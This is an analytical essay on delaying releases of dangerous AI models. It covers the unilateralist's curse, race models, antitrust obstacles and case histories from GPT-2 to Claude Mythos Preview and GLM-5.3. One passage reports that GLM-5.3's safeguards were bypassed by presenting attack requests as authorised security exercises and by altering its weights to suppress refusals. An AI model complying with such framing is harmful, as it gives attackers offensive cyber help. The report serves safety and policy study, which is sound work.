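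The developer of an open-weight model can host it before publishing the weights, but cannot undo the publication. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days, which was long enough to notice an obvious fault in conversation but probably too short to discover how people misuse the model over time. A hosted trial also can't show what people could do by retraining the weights, so the developer has to test that separately. Even then, as the think tank CNAS (2024) points out, someone may later invent a technique that unlocks dangerous abilities in weights already published.

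A good hosted trial can still justify publication. Suppose a trial that would detect a harmful model half the time finds nothing. The chance that the model is harmful then falls from 10% to about 5.3%. If the model has two periods of useful life left, this is just below the 5.9% threshold at which irreversible release becomes better than waiting another period.

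## Why one developer's caution seldom decides the outcome

A developer that delays a release controls only its own model. If a competitor has a similar model, the public gets the capability when the competitor releases it, however good the first developer's reasons for waiting were. The effect of one developer's caution depends on how many others could release a similar model, how well they judge the danger, and how they react to each other.

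### The earliest release counts

Imagine four developers working towards the same dangerous capability. The leader could release it today, and the others will be ready in 2, 5 and 9 months. Each releases as soon as it can unless it has decided to hold back.

| Who holds back | When the capability becomes available |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Today |
| The second developer only | Today |
| The leader only | After 2 months |
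| The first two | After 5 months |
| The first three | After 9 months |
| All four | When one of them gives way or a fifth catches up |

Even if the leader never releases its model, its restraint delays the first public release by only 2 months. The second developer's restraint causes no delay by itself, but adds 3 months if the leader also holds back. Each can truthfully say that acting alone would achieve little, although together they would delay the release by 5 months.

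The dates aren't entirely fixed, because a release helps others catch up. If the second developer needs 3 months instead of 2 when it can't study the leader's model, the leader's restraint delays public access to the capability by 3 months. The form of release matters too. If the second developer will only host its model and the third will publish weights after 5 months, a leader that hosts its model instead of publishing the weights delays the first irreversible release by 5 months, even though the public can use the capability from the first day. Measured lags between the best models and the best open-weight ones are mostly between three and ten months, which suggests that delays of this length are realistic.

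### The unilateralist's curse

Developers who care only about the common good can still release a harmful model, because it takes only one of them to misjudge it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of five developers has a 0.1 probability of wrongly judging a release safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is

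1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41, or about 41%.

If each of *N* developers independently has a probability *p* of releasing a model by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 10%, that chance is about 41% for five developers and 88% for twenty. If one of the five resolves never to release, the chance falls only to 34%, because the other four can still make the mistake.

In the paper's mathematical model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. When the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person mistakenly acts about 16% of the time, but at least one of four people does so about 50% of the time. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of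 an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth.

One of the paper's historical examples is the release of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced them. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

#### What shared evidence changes

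Sharing evidence can reduce the 41% chance of a harmful release slightly or almost to zero, depending on what the developers share. If all five rely on the same safety test, the chance falls to 10% because they are right or wrong together, but when the test is wrong, all five release.

If developers each have their own evidence and combine it, their errors partly cancel out. With normally distributed errors, five developers who acted on the average of their estimates would release the harmful model about 0.2% of the time. Real developers are somewhere between these cases, since they use many of the same public tests but also keep some results private.

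Bostrom and colleagues warn that sharing information is often burdensome, that the parties may not know who the others are, and that the information itself may be dangerous. A laboratory that has found an easy way to strip a model's safeguards has good reason not to tell its competitors. People who have studied the same facts can also disagree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even AI developers who try to act responsibly are likely to differ over what is safe.

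#### The proposed remedies

Someone who cannot consult the others can allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking what they should do if their estimate of the action's value were the most optimistic in the group. In one of the paper's examples, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimate is positive. In a group of two, each person should go ahead only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it exceeds 1. A developer that knows others have similar models should therefore demand stronger evidence of safety than if it had the only one.

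Developers can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They might follow existing laws or customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they believe a majority would approve. If the five developers voted, a majority would wrongly approve the harmful release in under 1% of cases. Requiring unanimous approval would block too many safe releases. If each developer also had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, at least one would veto it 41% of the time.

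Scientists have occasionally agreed to pause their research together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. AI developers would find a similar agreement harder, since they have more money at stake and some are in rival countries. A vote among developers also wouldn't stop one that intends to release its model whatever the result.

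Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may count against their advice, because people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were often too deferential to authority, which the curse helped correct. An AI company with a finished model and impatient investors is unlikely to hold back out of deference, so the objection seems weaker for AI releases than for whistleblowers.

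### A race between developers

The unilateralist's curse can occur without rivalry, but AI developers do compete, and competition can make each of them less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect with *n* teams racing to build the first transformative AI.

Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

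A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds safely, the outcome is worth 1 − *e* to it, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

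*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. More teams and more enmity both lower the level of safety. A larger *μ* raises it, because ability then counts for more and cutting corners for less. The paper also solves the cases where each team knows its own capability and where all capabilities are public. For *μ* = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

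| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every case in the table, though it can reduce the danger in other cases, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Knowing more about the teams' capabilities increases the risk because teams can see when recklessness will help them win. If the leader knows that another team is close behind, it cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

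#### One careful team

The rules of Armstrong and colleagues' model can be applied to a case they don't consider, in which one team insists on full precautions. Two equally hostile teams that don't know their capabilities normally both choose a safety level of 0.5 out of 1. If one switches to full safety and the other doesn't change, the careful team wins only one race in eight. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 44%, so the careful team gives up most of its chance of winning for a small reduction in risk.

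The result is much better if the other team knows about the commitment. That team no longer has to take such large risks to win, so its best choice is to raise its safety to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. The careful team also benefits, since its chance of a safe win rises from 25% to 33%. But it could raise that chance to 41% by secretly lowering its safety to 0.82 as well. The other team therefore has reason to doubt the promise.

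#### Races that last longer

In the 2013 model, everyone chooses once and the race has a single finish, whereas real developers can watch each other and respond. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports that later work on information reached a different result, with publicly revealing capabilities reducing risk except in highly competitive races where cutting corners almost guaranteed a win.

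*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits until either the research or its rival catches up. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, so what each firm expects of the other can determine which occurs. Competition therefore doesn't always force firms to race, but this holds only for large risks. If profits would grow by 20% a year when both firms race, and safety research advances at half their top speed, then keeping pace with that research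 pays as well as racing only once the danger of racing is equivalent to a 10% annual chance of ruin. A firm that counted harm to other people would slow down at a lower level of risk.

In this model of the race, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm that can improve its internal AI systems in secret may build a large lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues conclude instead that openness makes restraint harder, because the teams in their model never get a chance to respond. Companies release AI systems repeatedly, so the newer assumption that rivals can respond seems closer to reality, although it might fail if one breakthrough decided the race.

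There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices gave a higher immediate payoff but added to a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

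The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction. In further analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and falling behind tended to make them less safe. The researchers examined these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. In this experiment, setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too.

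### Would each hold back if sure of the others?

The argument for racing often treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush, although both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. These invented payoffs show the difference:

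| A developer's choice | Prisoner's dilemma: rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: rival rushes | Stag hunt: rival holds back | Stag hunt: rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, then in the prisoner's dilemma holding back is worth 3*p* on average and rushing is worth 3*p* + 1, so rushing is better however much the developer trusts its rival. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 4*p* and rushing is worth 2*p* + 1, so the developer should hold back if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too.

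*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, identifies five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate: they trust each other, they gain a lot if all of them cooperate, they lose a lot if none do, they lose little if they cooperate and a rival doesn't, and they gain little by taking advantage of a rival that cooperates.

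Small changes in these conditions can alter the outcome. If a developer that holds back alone in the stag hunt gets 0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because customers reward its caution, it needs to be only 33% confident that its rival will hold back too. In the prisoner's dilemma, if legal liability reduces the payoff from rushing alone from 4 to 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, and a developer should hold back if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will. Askell and colleagues think that laws, liability and market pressure explain why drug companies, which also gain from speed, don't usually race to the bottom on safety.

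It isn't clear which game AI developers are playing. Public calls by AI companies for a joint slowdown don't answer the question, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, since a company that breaks an agreement can expect its rivals to stop cooperating. Askell and colleagues also admit that being first may matter less than they assume, because followers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. That would make a race less likely. The risk of a race rises when competitors are close, because a small cut in safety can then change who leads.

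*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study a similar choice for governments, in which two states decide whether to pause work on superintelligence. Both pause if they fear losing control of it enough, and both race if they fear this too little, especially when they are almost level. Between these extremes there can be a stag hunt, where each state is willing to pause if it trusts the other to do the same. There can also be a case where the leader pauses but the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. Trust wouldn't help in that case, because the weaker state would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause.

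### "If we don't, someone else will"

People who argue that the capability will arrive anyway are often right, but this doesn't settle when it will arrive, in what form, or whether their own decision will affect other developers. In the example of four developers, the leader can truthfully say that someone else will release the capability within 2 months. If it does 10 units of harm a month, the argument excuses the leader for the harm that would have happened anyway, but not for the 20 units that its restraint would have prevented.

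The argument that a rival will publish anyway is strongest when the rival is certain to release an equally dangerous model at almost the same time, whatever the developer does, because holding back then protects almost nobody. It is much weaker if the rival is a year behind, plans to host its model instead of publishing the weights, or is waiting to see what the leader does. A rival's hosted model is a poor justification for publishing weights, because the rival can still withdraw it.

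A rival may also rush because it expects everyone else to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the prisoner's-dilemma argument partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the first two developers both say that someone else will release anyway, each gives the other a reason to believe it. A developer that makes this argument should therefore have evidence of its rival's plans, such as an announced release date, rather than just a general belief that competitors are reckless.

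When a rival is close behind, society loses little if a company waits, as in the earlier two-period example. The company may lose far more, because the rival takes its customers. This is one reason to prefer rules or agreements that cover all developers.

How much a short delay helps depends on the type of harm. Two months may be enough to patch the most important software that a model can attack, but probably not to retrain workers or pass a law.

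Restraint can also influence others by example, as the calculation with one careful team shows. This works only if rivals see the restraint and believe it will last. A company that secretly shelves a model sets no example, and one that announces a pause while still improving the model internally may make rivals more suspicious. Leaders are better placed to set an example than followers, who are easier to accuse of presenting their lateness as restraint.

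Over time, restraint can become a shared norm. Bostrom and colleagues describe a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information people might misuse, after two studies raised fears about biological weapons. The procedure had no legal force, but cautious editors no longer had to rely only on their own judgement. AI developers could likewise agree on what evidence they need before publishing weights. Developers outside the agreement could still ignore it, but they could no longer claim that everyone else was doing the same.

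### Competition law as an obstacle

Antitrust law may limit companies' ability to hold back together. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others under the "rule of reason".

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes an agreement to pause as a difficult case under antitrust law. Developers might agree to tell each other when a model shows dangerous abilities and to stop work together until they have adequate safeguards. This could be the most useful form of cooperation, but a court might treat it as an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic violation. A company that pauses on its own avoids the problem because it has made no agreement. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing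 with a responsible project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. Helping would probably require the other company's consent, so it might create an unlawful agreement.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites no case in which competition authorities have challenged a safety agreement between AI developers, but he worries that legal uncertainty alone will discourage developers from cooperating. He quotes a 2024 request from Anthropic for regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allows. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public, possibly because they feared legal scrutiny of anything further. A company that would rather not cooperate can also use competition law as an excuse.

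Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives joint research some protection but excludes agreements to restrict output. A narrow amendment could allow temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and that officials can review. Felstead also suggests copying a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. That would help developers pool their evidence, but wouldn't by itself permit a joint pause.

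The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act sooner by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Developers can also ask the department to review a particular plan in advance, though Felstead considers this more burdensome.

Legal suspicion of such agreements is justified. Three large companies that agreed to delay their next models might make the world safer, but they would also save money on development and could keep charging for old models without fear of a better one. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of a managed slowdown expect it to protect established firms. An exemption should therefore require the companies to name the danger, set an end date and let an outside authority check both. Developers outside the agreement could still release their models. If only the first two of the four developers signed,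 they would have 5 months before the third was ready.

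## Models held back, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

Since 2019 several developers have held back finished models because they worried that people would misuse them. The delays lasted from two weeks to almost two years. In most cases a rival offered something similar before the delay ended, so much of a delay's value depended on how people used the time.

### The early cases

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019, but at first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science graduates from Brown University, had published their own model of the same size, which took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train. During those nine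 months, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing GPT-2's text was and how well software could detect it. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

An article in Mint recalls that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare for GPT-2. Far more powerful models have since appeared without a catastrophe, so the alarm over GPT-2 now looks unwarranted. Waiting was not necessarily a mistake, because OpenAI could not have known in February what it had learned by November. But the wait could hardly have achieved much more, since two people with a modest budget were able to end it.

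In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. OpenAI admitted users gradually from a waiting list while it improved the filters against violent and sexual images and fake pictures of real people. In August Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list five weeks later. By then, anyone who wanted a picture that DALL-E 2 would refuse to make could download Stable Diffusion.

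Google presented LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it could make false or offensive statements. Two of its developers left and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot in September 2022. Anthropic had finished the first version of Claude in summer 2022 and also held it back, by its own account to test it further and to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. Google and Anthropic both released their chatbots in March 2023, 22 months after Google presented LaMDA and more than six months after Anthropic finished the first version of Claude.

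In all four cases, the developers mostly used the time to study and improve their own systems. Outsiders could do little to prepare for fake text or a persuasive chatbot, because no single repair would have protected them. Programmers, by contrast, can fix software flaws one by one before an attacker finds them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The company said the model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It gave access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, whose members included Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike.

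Amodei, by now Anthropic's chief executive, was again asking for time to prepare. Anthropic had built and tested the model, and as Mint points out, it stood to gain if people believed its model was far ahead of the rest. It offered to pay the first $100 million of Glasswing's computing costs, after which members would pay five times the price of its previous best model. But Google, a direct competitor, had little reason to join a publicity campaign for Anthropic. Mint also expected some opposition from the US government, which collects flaws that others have not found for use against its adversaries and would lose some of them if Glasswing succeeded.

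Independent evidence supports part of Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker needs to do both. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI found weaker evidence that the model was also much better at finding flaws.

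Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Some people argued that Mythos Preview had never been special, since OpenAI had launched a comparable model and no disaster had followed.

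Epoch AI attributes part of that argument to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some tests used an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, but Glasswing's members received a much stronger one. Several tests were also too easy to show differences between the best models. On the combined index, GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's model had come close enough to weaken the case for keeping Mythos Preview from ordinary users, but it could not write exploits as well.

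Anthropic ended part of its own restraint nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, when it released Fable 5. It still reserved the version with fewer safeguards for vetted organisations. That restriction lasted longer and matters more to an attacker, but it would stop protecting software once somebody published the weights of an equally capable model.

### Z.ai's two weeks

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted an observer who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. They also noted that Z.ai described its plan to start with a few partners and widen access responsibly in language similar to Project Glasswing's. Anthropic's example may therefore have had some influence on a competitor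 in another country, though the delay was short.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The model also became much better at exploiting flaws. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company had not intended such a large increase.

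Z.ai had a serious argument for publishing the model anyway. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the company held that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools, instead of depending on a few companies with closed models. It offered to check selected open-source projects for flaws. Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's members, and a volunteer whose code runs on millions of machines might not be among them.

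Z.ai also promised in the plan that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. But according to Axios, the company acknowledged that it would lose this control once it published the weights.

Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later, as planned. noze describes the licence as permissive for everyone except the very largest companies. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that modified versions with weaker safeguards appeared within days of the launch.

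On 29 September, Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The model refused openly malicious requests, but simple techniques got past its safeguards. It complied 64% of the time when researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise, and every time after they altered its weights to suppress refusals. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own filtered models, though nobody outside the company can alter those models' weights.

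Two other groups met even less resistance. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks the firm gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Researchers at Epoch AI used the model through several commercial hosts to attack a browser in a test environment, and none of the hosts stopped them. An attacker may therefore not need to own expensive chips or modify the weights. If Z.ai used the two weeks mainly to strengthen the safeguards, the delay added little protection.

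### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos

Organisations with different interests have compared GLM-5.3 with the leading closed models. Their results range from near equality to a gap of more than half a year.

| Who ran the test | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding and confirming known flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, with partial credit | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
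| Z.ai | Exploits written within a six-hour budget | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of a program | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |
| CAISI | Combined cyber tests | | About 4 months behind the US frontier |
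| Epoch AI | Combined cyber tests | | 6 to 7 months behind closed models |

Anthropic's ExploitBench result attracted the most attention. The test uses the same 41 Chrome flaws that the British and American institutes used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, more than half of such comparisons between two equally capable models would show a gap at least this large.

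The 410 attempts were probably not independent, because they could have been ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws. A model that can exploit a flaw once can often do it again, so 50 successes might come from as few as five flaws. The true difference between the models could therefore be considerably larger or smaller than the difference between their totals.

The two companies used different scores and different versions of Mythos on ExploitBench, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Z.ai's figures include credit for intermediate steps and compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. GLM-5.3 may complete almost as many attacks as Mythos Preview and still fall well short of Mythos 5.

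Z.ai had an interest in making its model look strong, and nobody had independently verified its results when it announced them. Yet it reported a clear disadvantage in writing exploits. Anthropic sells closed models and wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3, so it benefits if an open-weight competitor looks dangerous. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The academic tests are not entirely separate from the companies either. Z.ai used ExploitGym for the timed comparison, and Anthropic says researchers at four institutions developed it with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

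CAISI published its four-month estimate on 17 September. It has no model to sell, but it belongs to the US government, which wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Its comparison included American models available only to vetted users, so the lead for ordinary customers of the American companies was shorter than four months, if they had one at all.

CAISI's four-month estimate goes back from GLM-5.3's announcement to mid-April, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it agrees fairly well with Anthropic's view that Z.ai had caught up with that model. Barry's estimate for Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, which would mean it had not reached Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had still overtaken the other open-weight models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded in the test of taking full control of a program.

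If GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview, defenders had a head start of nearly five months, from Anthropic's announcement to Z.ai's publication of the weights. If it was weaker, the head start on Mythos Preview's full abilities lasted longer. Z.ai's two-week wait made up about a tenth of the nearly five months.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic credits Glasswing's members with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. It expected further increases because flaws often enter the public records long after they are discovered.

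The companies that used the model were mostly impressed. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, said that leading models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of the company's usual testing in under three weeks. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. These companies had received early access to a valuable product, but they knew their own software better than any outside tester.

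The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. The security startup AISLE also claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview.

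Glasswing's results may therefore come as much from money and attention as from the new model. A company that spends far more on searching its code will find more flaws, even with an older tool. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Those advantages still save a lot of work, because people have to check each report before anyone can act on it.

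Anthropic could have paid for the same search for flaws while selling the model to everyone, but the delay gave defenders months when they could use it and most attackers could not. Defenders had to fix as many of the discovered flaws as possible in that time, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it.

Fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them. Z.ai said that its models and outside security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of these, or about 2%, when it announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai was keeping the others confidential while it notified the projects. Some maintainers may have quietly repaired their software, but they are unlikely to have repaired most of the remaining flaws in the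 two weeks before Z.ai published the weights.

The speed of repair limits the value of a delay. Suppose, for example, that defenders report 200 real flaws to a small project at the start of a 20-week head start. If its volunteers can fix five a week, half the flaws will remain when attackers get a similar model. If the project receives enough money or help to fix ten a week, none will remain. In this example, doubling the speed of repair does as much as doubling the delay, and the project can arrange faster repairs without cooperation from rival AI developers.

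A head start reduces the number of old flaws, but programmers keep introducing new ones as they add code, including code written by AI models. A better model may find weaknesses that the first one missed. The project therefore also has to check new code with tools at least as good as the attackers'.

### From a published fix to a protected user

A security fix can help attackers before it protects users. Open-source developers usually work in public, so a fix may be visible for days or weeks before users receive the updated program. During this period, called the patch gap, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong.

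Turning a public security fix into a working exploit used to take considerable skill. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it for an unsophisticated attacker. They gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

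The cost of about $1,000 per version excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. A first attacker might face similar costs, but could reuse or sell the setup. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

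The researchers spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome and failed to break into it, but they warn that a better model or more advanced instructions might succeed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

These results mean that a head start should be used to deliver updates faster as well as to fix more flaws. When Glasswing's members repair an open-source program, the published fix may contain clues to the flaw that attackers can now interpret with GLM-5.3. Suppose an attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an exploit, and programmers publish fixes at random times between updates. If updates come every four weeks, the attacker can use the exploit for an average of about 12 days before the next update. With weekly updates, the average falls to about 1.8 days.

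Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but most fixes would still be public for more than two days before an update, and some users take much longer to install it. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they can send them to users. That would help even against attackers with open-weight models, but open-source projects would have to give up some of the openness that lets outsiders check their work.

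Keeping source code private offers only partial protection. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update fixes, even though Microsoft does not publish the source code. Ament and colleagues have not tested open-weight models on this task but expect them to improve at it.

### The disclosures and attacks of October

Five major security incidents became public between 16 and 23 October, and people in the industry began talking about "Black October". *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, separates the flaws that attackers used from those that only caused alarm.

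The most widely discussed flaws were in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites reportedly use. Experts had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible but had never made one work. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that two groups of defenders used AI to find the flaws. The firm Calif used OpenAI's leading models as part of an OpenAI programme to repair open-source software, and Google's security company Wiz used its own models.

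Details of the attack then leaked before the PHP Foundation had a fix ready. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had found critical flaws in PHP, which drew far more attention to them. Volunteers did much of the repair work, and the first fixes did not cover older versions of the language. Sundararajan reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions.

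Successful attacks were much rarer. Attackers took complete control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, two of them at an organisation affiliated with the US government. But an attack built for one system seldom works on another without changes, and Wiz had not seen a complete, successful attack in its own data. In a separate incident, criminals used flaws in the media program Plex to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Hacktron knew of no attacks using the most severe flaw disclosed that week, which was in the programming platform GitLab.

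None of this shows that open-weight models caused the attacks. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the computers behind the firewall attacks, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. When Hacktron tested how quickly models could adapt the PHP attack to a new target, leading closed models did it within hours and the open models failed. The company expects that difference to shrink.

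The events of October are also mixed evidence for giving defenders early access. Defenders with strong models found a weakness that people had failed to demonstrate for two decades, and most owners of PHP websites could install a fix before anyone broke in. But finding the flaw also started a race that the volunteers were poorly prepared for. Amazon's sensors recorded an attempt to exploit it on 17 October, four days before the public disclosure, and Amazon could not explain how the attacker had obtained the details.

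### Would an open-weight Mythos have been tolerable?

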